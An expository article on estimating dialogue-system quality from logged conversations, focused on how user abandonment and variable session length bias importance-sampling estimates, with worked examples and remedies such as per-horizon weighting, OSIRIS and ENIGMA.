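# User abandonment and session length in the offline evaluation of dialogue systems

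## How recorded conversations are used to judge a different system

A dialogue system, such as a customer-service bot, a companion app or a general assistant like ChatGPT, is a program that holds conversations with people. Developers produce new versions of these systems faster than they can test them on users. Offline evaluation estimates how well a new version would do by using recordings of conversations that people had with another version. The theory is simplest when every conversation has the same number of turns, but real conversations vary in length. Some users leave after one reply because it settled their question, some leave because it was useless, and others stay for an hour. The system's replies influence who leaves and when, so they also influence how much data each conversation yields and which outcomes evaluators can observe.

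### Sessions, policies and value

A session is one conversation between a user and a system, from the first message to the last one logged. A turn is one user message and the system's reply to it. If a user asks for a refund, the system asks for an order number, the user supplies it and the system sends a confirmation, the session has two turns. The session length, written T, is the number of turns.

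Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, treat a conversation as a series of decisions by the system, with the human as the environment that responds. The system chooses its replies according to a policy, usually a language model, which gives each possible reply a probability based on the conversation so far. The logging policy (often called the "behavior policy") is the system that produced the recorded sessions. The target policy is the system being evaluated.

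A reward is a number that measures the quality of a turn or a whole session, such as a star rating, or 1 if the user got a solution and 0 if not. Jiang and colleagues give every turn but the last a reward of zero and score the whole conversation at its end. The value of a policy is the expected total reward of a session under it, which is the average over a very large number of sessions if that policy were live. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from sessions that the logging policy produced.

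### Why teams work from logs

The direct way to find a system's value is an A/B test, which gives the new version to a random share of users and the old version to the rest. But there are not enough users to test every version this way. In online advertising, where much of this work began, *Beyond IPS* (2026) describes a team that had many candidate policies and could test only a few of them live, so the offline estimates had to at least rank the candidates correctly. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that traffic, cost and business risk limit live tests, while development keeps producing candidates, including copies of the same model saved at different points in its training.

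*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) points out that live experiments can be expensive and unethical, and can leave participants worse off. For dialogue, the usual alternative to live users has been paid human testers, which Jiang and colleagues consider too costly to use at scale. *Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (Gao, Lei and colleagues, 2021), a survey of systems that talk with users to find out what to recommend, names off-policy evaluation and simulated users as two practical substitutes.

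A simpler method is to replay old conversations with the new model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes doing this with about 1.3 million recorded conversations. The procedure cuts each conversation off after a user message and has the new model write the next reply. Graders then check the new replies for unwanted behavior. The forecasts of how often a behavior would occur after release were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

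That method is a good way to learn what a model would write next. It cannot give the value of a session, because the recorded user was answering the old reply, and nobody knows how they would have answered the new one or whether they would have answered at all. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper on the method by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls it a single-turn approximation. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in their preliminary experiments, but their graders judged only the final reply, and a user's reasons for staying or leaving have little bearing on that judgment. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) states the general obstacle that a policy cannot produce a multi-turn conversation by itself.

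### Reweighting the sessions that exist

Importance sampling avoids the obstacle without inventing user messages. It keeps the recorded sessions unchanged and weights each one according to how likely the target policy would have been to give the same replies.

For each turn t, take the probability that the target policy gives to the logged reply and divide it by the probability that the logging policy gave it, both given the conversation up to that point. Call this ratio ρ(t). The importance weight of the session is the product over all its turns:

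w = ρ(1) × ρ(2) × … × ρ(T)

With n recorded sessions, whose total rewards are G₁ to Gₙ, the estimate of the target policy's value is

(w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

The weight has no term for the user's behavior. Murphy (2025) shows why in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field. The probability of a whole session is a product in which the system's probabilities alternate with those of its environment, here the user. Dividing the session's probability under the target policy by its probability under the logging policy cancels the user's factors, including the probability of leaving, since leaving is one way a user can respond to a reply. This holds only if users react to a given conversation in the same way whichever system wrote it. It fails if the new system is also slower or has a worse reputation.

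As an example of the formula, suppose every session lasts exactly two turns. At turn 1 the system either asks a clarifying question or guesses what the user wants, and at turn 2 it gives either a short answer or a long one. The logging policy chooses each option with probability 0.5. The target policy asks with probability 0.8 and guesses with probability 0.2, then gives a short answer with probability 0.75 and a long one with probability 0.25. The log holds four sessions, one for each combination of choices.

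| Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Ratios | Weight | Reward | Weight × reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| question | short | 1.6 × 1.5 | 2.4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| question | long | 1.6 × 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| guess | short | 0.4 × 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| guess | long | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The old system's average reward is 0.5, and the estimate for the new one is 2.6 / 4 = 0.65. If these replies always lead to these rewards, a direct calculation gives the same answer. The new system would take the first path with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and the last with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which add up to 0.65. A real log will not contain exactly one session of each kind, so its estimate will vary around the true value.

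Murphy notes that the scatter averages out to the right answer, provided that the logging policy gives some probability to every session that the target policy could produce. A log from a system that always guesses therefore cannot be used to evaluate one that asks. The evaluator also needs the logging policy's probabilities, or an estimate of them if nobody saved them. A common refinement, per-decision importance sampling, reduces the noise by weighting the reward at each turn only by the ratios up to that turn, since later replies cannot change an earlier reward. The number of factors in a weight still grows with the length of the session, and *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) explains why this tends to give longer sequences smaller weights, which complicates comparisons between systems.

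Evaluators of language models often simplify the problem before applying these methods. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, had logs from a health coach with seven users, 23 sessions and 280 rated turns. They described each reply by which tool the coach called, if any, and whether it wrote concisely or in detail, instead of using the probability of the exact reply. They estimated the logging probabilities from the logs and weighted each turn separately. They do not claim an unbiased value for whole sessions. Weighting turns separately takes the conversation before each turn as given, so it ignores any effect the new policy would have had on the number of turns.

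### Session length depends on the system

The number of turns in a conversation varies a great deal. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of 142,808 chatbot conversations from five platforms, averages 4.62 turns per conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) breaks down part of the same data by platform. Conversations with Perplexity, an AI search service, have a mean of 1.6 exchanges and a median of 1. Those with ChatGPT have a mean of 7.5 and those with Google's Gemini 11.2, but the median for both is 3 because a minority of very long conversations pulls the means up.

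These gaps do not show that the systems caused the difference, because people use search services and chatbots for different tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come much closer to showing causation in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*. They randomly assigned 9,586 new users of the platform Agnes AI to one of two personas, one warm and engaging, the other concise and neutral. Both personas had the same underlying model and features, and differed only in the written instructions given to the model. Over 18 days, the warm persona raised the total number of chat rounds, which correspond closely to turns, by 24.2%. Part of this increase came from people returning more often, as the number of sessions rose by 8.1%.

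First sessions give the cleaner comparison, and Li and colleagues grouped them by the user's opening message, which the user wrote before the persona replied. Users who opened with social talk had 16.0% more rounds under the warm persona, and users who opened by looking for information had 15.9% more. The researchers found no significant change among users who came to get a task done. A change of manner alone can therefore lengthen sessions, though apparently not for all users.

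An evaluator therefore has to treat T as a random quantity whose distribution depends on the policy. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medicine uses to study how long patients live, supplies two ways to describe it. The hazard of ending, h(t), is the probability that a session ends at turn t, given that it has lasted until then. When time comes in whole steps, as turns do, the hazard is an ordinary probability and cannot exceed 1, a point that *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) makes because the continuous version can. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a session lasts beyond turn t. To last beyond turn t a session must escape ending at each turn up to t, which gives the product in *Deep Learning for Survival Analysis* (2023):

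S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Suppose half of all sessions end at turn 1, 40% of those still going end at turn 2, and the rest end at turn 3. The hazards are 0.5, 0.4 and 1. The probability that a session continues beyond turn 1 is 0.5, beyond turn 2 is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and beyond turn 3 is 0.

The expected length is the sum of the survival probabilities, starting from S(0), which is 1 because every session has at least one turn:

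E[T] = S(0) + S(1) + S(2) + …

Here that is 1 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.8 turns. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) states the general result that the mean of any non-negative quantity equals the area under its survival function. This holds for sessions because S(0) is the share that have a first turn, S(1) is the share that have a second, and so on, so adding the shares counts every turn once. Applied work often stops the sum at some maximum time, as *Contrastive Learning of Temporal Distinctiveness for Survival Analysis in Electronic Health Records* (2023) does. If some sessions run past the maximum, the result is below the true mean.

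A user decides whether to continue after reading the latest reply, so a policy that produces different replies has a different hazard h(t), and therefore a different survival function S(t) and expected session length. *EmoHarbor* (2026) plots survival curves for several models that offered emotional support to simulated users, and the curves differ by model.

### Four ways a session can end

The hazard counts endings without regard to their cause, and the causes differ in what they imply about the system.

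A user may leave a conversation because they have what they came for, which is completion, or before they get it, which is abandonment. Gao and colleagues include both outcomes when they describe older recommender systems, which took feedback one suggestion at a time, as repeating the exchange "until the user finds satisfactory items or gives up". In *EmoHarbor*, the simulated users often quit early, mainly because the support was not helping, and the evaluation counts these exits as failures of the model.

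Sometimes the system ends the session. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) announced that two versions of the company's assistant could close a conversation in extreme cases of persistent abuse. Such an ending is an action of the policy, so its probability stays in the importance weight, whereas the probability that a user leaves cancels out.

Finally, the recording may stop for reasons unrelated to either party. *EmoHarbor* allows at most 15 turns. Agnes AI keeps one endless thread per user, so Li and colleagues had to divide it into sessions. They started a new session after 30 minutes of silence, and their main results held with 60 and 90 minutes. A user who returns after 40 minutes with the same problem has two short sessions under the 30-minute rule but one longer session under the others. Statisticians use the term censoring when observation stops before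 the quantity of interest has appeared, leaving only a lower limit or a partial record.

Logs rarely record why a conversation ended. In the three sets of chatbot conversations examined in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), users said goodbye in 23.2%, 11.5% and 11.8% of conversations, and the rest ended without a farewell. A goodbye shows that the user meant to leave, but not that they were satisfied, since a polite person may say it after a useless answer. Dropout is ignorable if the recorded conversation explains who leaves, and nonignorable if leaving also depends on unrecorded factors.

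### A worked case: two systems, 200 users

In a hypothetical example, systems A and B each have 100 randomly assigned users and at most two turns per session. No session ends early for technical reasons, and the evaluator knows which users got a solution, although this information is usually unavailable.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at turn 1, then left | 50 | 10 |
| Left unsolved after turn 1 | 10 | 30 |
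| Continued to turn 2 | 40 | 60 |
| Of those who continued: solved at turn 2 | 20 | 48 |
| Of those who continued: still unsolved | 20 | 12 |

People who accept every count in this table can still disagree about which system is better. They may count a user who left before the problem was solved as a failure, treat that user's outcome as unobserved, or exclude the user from the comparison. Some would look first at how many users stayed for a second turn.

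## Why estimates from logs can favour systems whose sessions end early

If system B had never been live, evaluators would have to estimate its results by reweighting system A's sessions, and importance weights behave very differently in long sessions than in short ones. This method is right on average, but with a log of ordinary size it can make the worse of two candidate systems look better because that system does well in short sessions.

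### The average weight and the typical weight

Consider a single turn. Let b(a) be the probability that the logging policy gives reply a, and e(a) the probability that the target policy gives it. The ratio for that reply is e(a)/b(a). If the logging policy could produce every reply that the target could, the average ratio over the logging policy's replies is

Σ b(a) × e(a)/b(a) = Σ e(a) = 1

The same holds at every later turn, regardless of the conversation so far, so the product over any fixed number of turns also averages 1.

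The typical weight is another matter. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log w = log ρ(1) + log ρ(2) + … + log ρ(T)

For any positive quantity that varies, the average of the logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). The average ratio is 1 and log 1 is 0, so the logarithm of the ratio is negative on average at each turn where the two policies differ. The size of this negative average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policies, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Shen and colleagues use this argument to prove that adding turns always lowers the expected logarithm of the weight.

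Suppose each turn has two possible replies, X and Y. The logging policy gives each with probability 0.5, and the target policy gives X with probability 0.99 and Y with probability 0.01. The ratio is then 1.98 when the logged reply is X and 0.02 when it is Y. These ratios average 1, but their natural logarithms, 0.68 and −3.91, average −1.61, so each added turn multiplies the typical weight by about 0.2.

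| | 2 turns | 80 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 1 | 1 |
| Weight when half the replies are X | 0.04 | about 10⁻⁵⁶ |
| Largest possible weight | 3.9 | about 5 × 10²³ |
| Chance that a logged session has the largest weight | 1 in 4 | about 1 in 10²⁴ |
| Variance of the weight | 2.8 | about 2 × 10²³ |

At two turns, a log of a few hundred sessions contains many examples of every combination of replies, and the weights average close to 1, as they should. At 80 turns, 99% of the expected weight comes from sessions with at least 77 X replies, which the logging policy produces about once in 10¹⁹ sessions. A session needs at least 69 X replies to get a weight above 1, and that happens about once in 100 billion sessions. In any log that a company could collect, the 80-turn sessions would therefore have almost no weight.

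Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2020) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that, under standard conditions, the importance weight of a single session shrinks to zero as the session grows, at a rate set by the divergence between the policies. The average weight stays at 1 only because increasingly rare sessions receive increasingly large weights.

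The variance of the weight, or its scatter around the average, also grows with the number of turns. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula for independent ratios. If each ratio has variance d, the product of T ratios has variance (1 + d)ᵀ − 1. In the example d is 0.96, which is extreme. For a target that gives X with probability 0.6, much closer to the logging policy, d is 0.04, and the variance of the weight is 0.08 at two turns and 22 at 80.

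Two common refinements do not remove the problem. Per-decision importance sampling helps when rewards arrive early, but the weight on a rating at the end of the session still includes every ratio. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill also construct two-step examples in which the per-decision version has the higher variance, 0.24 against 0.12 in one of them. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, which introduces some bias but usually reduces the variance. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, show that in the worst case the number of sessions weighted importance sampling needs still doubles with every added turn. Methods that pad sessions to a common length and estimate how often each policy reaches each situation can avoid the long product of ratios, but they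 require further assumptions.

### Two candidates ranked in the wrong order

*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) shows how this affects a comparison between two candidates. Its simulation assigns each session at random to a chain of 2 steps or a chain of 80. In dialogue terms, half of the users leave after two turns and the other half after 80, whatever the system does. In short sessions each X earns a reward of 1 and each Y earns nothing; in long sessions the rewards are reversed.

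The logging policy chooses X and Y with equal probability. Of the two candidate systems, the X-system chooses X with probability 0.99 and the Y-system chooses Y with probability 0.99. The Y-system earns almost nothing in the short sessions but about 79 in each long one, so its value is 39.6, far above the X-system's 1.39.

| Median estimate over 100 simulations | X-system | Y-system |
|---|---|---|
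| Running the system itself | 1.39 | 39.52 |
| Importance sampling | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 1.98 | 0.020 |

Importance sampling reverses the order, scoring the X-system about a hundred times higher. Its estimates, 0.98 and 0.010, are almost exactly what each system earns from the short sessions alone, because the long sessions drop out of the calculation. Weighted importance sampling roughly doubles both estimates because it divides by the sum of the weights, which is only half of what it should be.

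The average weight in a log should be close to 1, so the average of about 0.5 here is a useful warning sign. An evaluator who uses only the weighted version will not notice the shortfall, because dividing by the sum of the weights hides it.

Users in this simulation leave at the same time under every system, so the reversal is not caused by one system driving people away. The paper mentions students in an educational game and users chatting with a dialogue system as cases where the reversal could do practical harm, because "a bad policy may cause a user to leave the system sooner". The sessions that remain visible after weighting would then be the short ones that bad systems tend to produce.

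### How an unbiased estimate can pick the worse system

An estimate can be right on average and still favour the wrong system most of the time. In a shorter 2018 version of the paper, Doroudi and colleagues explain this with a single decision. Action 1 always gives a reward of 0.1, and action 2 always gives a reward of 1. The logging policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9. The new policy always takes action 2, so it is clearly better.

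Suppose the log contains one session. With probability 0.9 it shows action 1, which the new policy would never take, so the weight is 0 and the new policy's estimated value is 0. The old policy's estimate is 0.1, so it ranks higher. With probability 0.1 the log shows action 2. The weight is then 1/0.1 = 10, and the new policy's estimate is 10, ten times too high. These estimates average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is correct, but an evaluator who picks the policy with the higher estimate picks the worse policy 90% of the time.

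More data helps, but for any log size, the problem persists if action 2 is rare enough. If the logging policy takes action 2 with probability p, a log of n sessions contains no instance of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at least one half when p is below roughly 0.69/n, or about 0.0007 for 1,000 sessions. Long sessions easily produce probabilities this small. Doroudi and colleagues calculate that a fair comparison needs over 10¹⁴ sessions when a reward depends on one exact sequence of 50 two-way choices and the logging policy chooses at random.

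By "fair" they mean that the better policy wins at least half the time, whatever the size of the log. They prove that importance sampling meets this standard for two policies if

w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ ≤ D × √(2n / ln 2)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the largest weights that each policy could give a session, V₁ and V₂ are the largest total rewards, D is the difference between the true values, and n is the number of sessions. The largest weight grows exponentially with session length, so the condition soon becomes impossible to meet. For the X-system and the Y-system, it requires about 10⁴⁸ sessions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Doroudi and colleagues call the inequality behind it loose, so a smaller log might be enough. The evaluator also has to guess D, which the evaluation was meant to measure.

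Such errors can also occur when sessions are equally long. In another of their simulations, every session has 200 steps. A short-sighted policy collects small immediate rewards, while a patient policy forgoes them for a larger reward that requires a long run of correct choices. Both policies are equally far from the logging policy. With 1,000 sessions, importance sampling ranked the short-sighted policy higher about 60% of the time, and weighted importance sampling about 95% of the time. This suggests that a dialogue system that asks several questions before solving a problem may be at a disadvantage even against systems with sessions of the same length.

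### Estimating each length separately

The problem in the first simulation comes from comparing weights across sessions of different lengths. Doroudi and colleagues propose avoiding this comparison with per-horizon weighted importance sampling, where "horizon" means length. The method groups the logged sessions by number of turns and computes an ordinary weighted estimate within each group, which is the sum of weight × reward divided by the sum of the weights. It then averages the group estimates, giving length l a share W(l).

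The difficulty is how to choose the shares, and they consider three options.

- **Logged shares:** W(l) is the proportion of logged sessions that had length l. This is correct if the system has no influence on length.
- **True target shares:** W(l) is the probability that a session under the target policy has length l. This is the right choice in general, but nobody knows these probabilities unless they can run the target policy, as in a simulation.
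- **Estimated target shares:** each session counts as w^(1/T) towards its length, where T is its number of turns, and the total for each length is divided by the sum of the original weights.

A more principled way to estimate the target shares is to use the weights themselves, because the average weight among logged sessions of length l equals the target policy's share of such sessions divided by the logging policy's share. Doroudi and colleagues reject this option because it has the original problem. If the 80-turn sessions in a log have an average weight near zero, an evaluator cannot tell from that average alone whether the target policy rarely produces long sessions, or produces many and the log is too small to include any that resemble them.

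The exponent 1/T in the third option is a heuristic with no guarantee. It replaces the product of the ratios with their geometric mean, so that weights from long and short sessions have comparable sizes. In the simulation above, a 2-turn session has a weight of 0.60 on average and an 80-turn session 0.21, although both lengths are equally common under both systems. Short sessions therefore still get about three times the influence they should, down from a factor of 10⁵⁶.

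Doroudi and colleagues tested the options with 1,000 logged sessions and long chains of up to 80 steps. The ordinary estimates already favoured the wrong system when the long chain had 20 steps. With logged shares, the per-horizon estimate always picked the system a live test would have picked, and with estimated shares it almost always did.

Even when the estimates rank the two systems correctly, their values can be wrong. Of about 500 logged sessions with 80 turns, the one most like the Y-system will typically contain about 54 Y replies. Each additional Y reply multiplies a session's weight by 99, so that session dominates its group, and the group's estimate for the Y-system is about 54 when it should be 79. Similarly, the estimate for the X-system in long sessions is about 26 when it should be 0.8. Averaging the estimates for the two session lengths gives roughly 27 for the Y-system and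 14 for the X-system, against true values of 39.6 and 1.4. These estimates would help a team choose which system to launch, but would badly mislead it about whether the improvement justified its cost.

### When the system sets the length

In a real conversation the replies influence when the user leaves, so logged shares are the wrong choice. Doroudi and colleagues built a second simulation for this case. If the first action is X, the session ends with probability 0.05 after every action, so it lasts 20 turns on average. If the first action is Y, the probability is 0.01 and the average is 100 turns. Each action that matches the first one earns a reward, which is r for X and 1 for Y. Other actions earn nothing.

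The candidates are again two policies, one that chooses X with probability 0.99 and one that chooses Y with probability 0.99. When r is above 1, each X earns more than each Y, but the X policy's sessions have fewer turns. The two policies have equal value at r = 5, and below that the Y policy, which has longer sessions, is better.

The logging policy chooses at random, so about half of its sessions are of each kind and the average logged length is 60 turns. The X policy's sessions would average about 21 turns and the Y policy's about 99. Using logged shares gives both candidates the same mixture of lengths, which removes the main difference between them. Doroudi and colleagues report that importance sampling and weighted importance sampling were unfair at every value of r, and that the per-horizon estimate with logged shares was fair only at r = 1.

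Estimated shares did better, but the estimate still sometimes picked the wrong policy at r = 3 and did so more often than not at r = 4. The true values at r = 4 are about 98 and 78, so the better policy's value is about a quarter higher. Even with the true target shares, which were available only because this was a simulation, the estimate was sometimes wrong at r = 4. Knowing how long the new system's sessions will be is therefore not quite enough, because the evaluator still has to estimate what happens in the long ones from a log that contains few good matches.

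Shen and colleagues raise two objections to the per-horizon method in general. Splitting a log by session length can leave very few sessions in each group, and weighted importance sampling is most biased when groups are this small. The distribution of session lengths under the target policy is also hard to estimate, as the r = 4 case shows.

### Leaving irrelevant turns out of the weight

Shen and colleagues shorten the product instead. Their estimator, OSIRIS, leaves out the ratios for turns in situations they call irrelevant. A situation is irrelevant if every possible reply leads to the same expected total reward from that point on, given that later replies follow the target policy. Leaving out a ratio is equivalent to setting it to 1, as if the target policy matched the logging policy at that turn. If the choice of reply there does not affect the expected reward, the target policy's value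 does not change, and the estimate remains unbiased.

An evaluator has to identify the irrelevant situations from the log. For each situation, OSIRIS collects the rewards that followed it, weighted by the remaining ratios, and splits them into two groups according to whether the action taken was more likely under the target policy than under the logging policy. A statistical test then compares the two groups' averages. If the difference is not significant, OSIRIS treats the situation as irrelevant.

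Dropping a relevant turn by mistake biases the estimate, while keeping an irrelevant one only adds variance. With little data the test detects few differences, so the method drops most turns and the estimate moves towards the plain average of the logged rewards. An evaluator with a small log would therefore tend to conclude that the new system is about as good as the old one, even when it is better or worse.

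OSIRIS did well in a simulation designed to suit it, in which an agent wanders in a corridor before reaching an exit worth +5 or −5, and the wandering affects the length of a run but not its outcome. With 25 logged runs, the root mean squared error was 6.9 for importance sampling, 4.7 for per-horizon weighting and 3.6 for OSIRIS. However, the OSIRIS estimates averaged 1.3, while the true value was about 4.3. When Shen and colleagues changed the logging policy to wander less, the error of importance sampling fell to 3.7, and OSIRIS, at 3.8, had no advantage.

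They expect the greatest benefit where length and reward are unrelated. In their pole-balancing task, each step that the pole stays up earns 1 point, so length and reward are equal. They caution that dropping ratios there could move the estimate either towards the true value or away from it.

This limits what OSIRIS can do about users who leave. Suppose a travel assistant opens with either a joke or a plain greeting before it takes a booking. If the choice has no effect on whether users book, an evaluator can safely drop that turn. If the joke makes some users leave before booking, the evaluator has to keep that turn's ratio. OSIRIS can therefore remove idle turns from a long session, but not the turns that influence when users leave, unless leaving has no effect on the reward.

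The test is also hard to apply to dialogue because it requires many visits to the same state, and two free-text conversations are almost never in the same state. Shen and colleagues handled continuous measurements by sorting them into bins. An evaluator of dialogue would similarly have to group conversations by topic or stage, and the result would depend on the grouping.

### What language models add

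Most people spend far fewer than eighty turns with a chatbot (the ShareChat conversations averaged 4.62), but even a short conversation can produce a long product. A language model writes each reply as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of choosing between two replies, so the ratio for one turn is a product with one factor for each token. Five turns with replies of 300 tokens make a product of 1,500 factors.

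Mao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Clip Your Sequences Fairly*, measured such products in about 217,000 replies recorded while they trained models to solve mathematics problems. The standard deviation of the logarithm of the weight was about 0.03 for a single token and grew with the square root of the number of tokens. At 10,000 tokens it was about 3, so a weight could easily be 20 times too large or too small. These weights compared two versions of the same model a few training updates apart. An evaluator who compares last year's model with a new one should expect much greater differences.

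Training methods use these weights because they reuse replies written by a slightly older version of the model. Developers often clip the weights to keep them under control, cutting off any that fall outside a fixed range. Mao and colleagues found that when they used the full product, a fixed range clipped long replies more often than short ones, and their model's replies later grew very long and full of filler. They suggest that clipping had removed the penalties for long wrong answers. They then let the range widen with the square root of the reply's length, which made the clipping rate nearly constant and gave better results with the larger of their two models. Widening the fixed range for all replies did not help.

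Clipping raises the same issue in evaluation. Ozolcer and Bae clipped the ratios in their health-coaching study at 50, and at most 0.29% of them reached that limit, because each ratio covered only one turn. Applying the same limit to whole sessions in the earlier X and Y example would not affect 2-turn sessions, since their largest weight is 3.9, but it would reduce the average weight of 80-turn sessions from 1 to less than one billionth. Weighting single turns avoids this but can create the opposite imbalance. Ozolcer and Bae's average for tool outcomes counts every turn separately, so a 30-turn session has about 30 times the influence of a one-turn session.

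Other developers take a root of the weight. The training method GSPO raises the product to the power 1/L, where L is the number of tokens in the reply. Doroudi and colleagues used the same expression for their estimated shares, with turns in place of tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that the result is no longer a correct importance weight, so the correction is biased. They instead use the product up to each token, which is per-decision importance sampling, and let the clipping range grow with the square root of the token's position.

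In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that a model's replies became steadily shorter when they trained it with GSPO, but not when they used an older method under the same conditions. They attribute this partly to averaging over tokens, which gives each token in a short correct answer more influence than each token in a long one, and partly to clipping, which removed more wrong answers than right ones. Multiplying each reply's contribution by its length stopped the shortening. Replies also grew longer when the researchers added harder problems to the training data.

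These results apply only partly to sessions. The spread grows with length because the weight is a product, so it grows with the number of turns just as it does with the number of tokens. Training and evaluation differ in the downward drift of the logarithm. Mao and colleagues set the drift to zero because their two policies were so similar, and they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. The drift grows in proportion to length and the spread only with its square root, so the drift is the larger of the two in long sessions. In the X and Y example, it is about as large as the spread at two turns and six times as large at 80. As sessions get longer, a clipping range centred on a weight of 1 will eventually exclude nearly all of them, however wide it is at the start.

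Length also means different things in the two settings. The model decides when a reply ends, and a developer may reasonably want long and short replies to influence training equally. In a session, the user usually decides when to stop, and the evaluator is partly trying to learn how often the new system's users stay. A correction that equalises lengths by design would erase that information, as logged shares did in Doroudi and colleagues' second simulation.

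Successful training does not show that the importance weights are accurate either. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compared a version of GSPO with and without its importance weights and found that the learning curves mostly overlapped. The benefit appears to come from clipping, which prevents large updates. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) computed ratios for whole turns, which is closer to dialogue, and reported more stable training of agents that act over many turns. It also measured success by the trained agent's performance, which does not test whether the weights would give the right value for a system that nobody has run.

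Some researchers have stopped using the product for evaluation. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, consider session weights impractical for agents that act over many turns. They instead train a model of the environment on the logs and let the new agent interact with it, and they report that this ranks agents correctly across several kinds of task. Their agents work in environments such as a shopping website, which signals when a task is over. In a conversation the environment is a person, so such a simulator would have to predict when that person would leave, including after replies that the old system never gave.

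## The view that leaving is part of the outcome

Evaluators must decide how to count users who leave, whatever method they use to estimate a system's value. The simplest rule is to count only what the session delivered before the user left. In the example with 200 users, system A solved 50 problems at turn 1 and 20 at turn 2, while system B solved 10 and 48, so A scores higher, 70 to 58. B solved 80% of the problems that reached a second turn, against 50% for A, but 30 of B's users had already left without a solution.

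The argument for this rule is that real users can leave. An answer that would have come at turn 2 does not help someone who gave up at turn 1, and losing users before helping them is a fault like any other. An A/B test also counts only what users got before they left, so an estimate meant to predict a live system's results should include the users that system would lose. Under this rule, evaluators also do not have to guess how a session would have continued if the user had stayed.

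### The end as an absorbing state

Mathematically, the end of a session is an absorbing state, which Li, Li and Wu (2023) define in *Minimax Weight Learning for Absorbing MDPs* as a state where every step earns zero reward and leads back to the same state. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of decisions made one after another.) The three authors give dialogue as a natural example, along with board games and trips through a maze.

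Let V(t) be the expected reward from turn t onwards in a session that has reached turn t, and r(t) the expected reward at turn t itself. Since everything after the end is worth zero,

V(t) = r(t) + (1 − h(t)) × V(t+1)

where h(t) is the hazard of ending. System A solved half of the problems that reached turn 2, so its V(2) is 0.5. Its hazard at turn 1 was 0.6, which gives V(1) = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70. For B the same calculation is 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58.

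Many methods instead use a discount factor γ, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step of delay. Li, Li and Wu point out that this is equivalent to adding an absorbing state that the process enters with probability 1 − γ at each step. A discount factor of 0.9 therefore amounts to assuming that every session has a 10% chance of ending at each turn, whatever the system has just written. In the formula above, that chance can depend on the reply.

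### How ENIGMA handles sessions of different lengths

Jiang and colleagues built ENIGMA, an estimator for dialogue, on this treatment of endings. The family of methods they wanted to use works only on processes that never stop, so they had to turn separate sessions into such a process.

ENIGMA first pads every session to a common length, T_max, by adding dummy turns after the last real one. In a dummy turn, the only action available to any system is to go on to the next dummy turn, and the reward is zero. ENIGMA then links the last dummy turn of each session to the opening message of another, drawn at random, so the process runs forever.

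Jiang and colleagues prove that extending every session to T_max steps, with its reward counted once, preserves each system's value up to a constant factor. The average reward per step is the value divided by T_max. If T_max is 2, system A averages 0.35 per step and system B averages 0.29, and multiplying by 2 recovers their values of 0.70 and 0.58.

Linking the sessions without padding them would give the wrong answer, because the average would then be a rate per real turn. System A earns 0.70 over an average of 1.4 turns, or 0.50 per turn. A system that solved only 60 problems in 100 but always finished in one turn would earn 0.60 per turn and rank above System A.

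The next task is to estimate a ratio ζ(s, a) for each logged turn, where s is the conversation so far and a is the reply. The ratio is how often the target policy would produce the turn divided by how often the turn occurs in the log. The average of ζ × reward over the padded log is the target policy's average reward per step.

ENIGMA does not compute ζ from the two systems' reply probabilities, so it works even if nobody saved those of the logging policy. It relies on a balance condition: in a process that runs forever, arrivals at any situation must match departures from it. If ζ is correct, then for any function ν of a conversation and a reply, the quantity

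ζ(s, a) × [ν(s′, a′) − ν(s, a)]

averages zero over the log. Here s′ is the conversation one turn later, and a′ is the reply that the target policy would give at that point. One neural network estimates ζ while another searches for a ν that breaks the balance, and training improves each against the other. The only new text this requires is the target policy's own reply at each point in the logged conversations, and no user has to answer it. Both networks start from RoBERTa, a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text, so conversations with similar meanings tend to get similar ratios.

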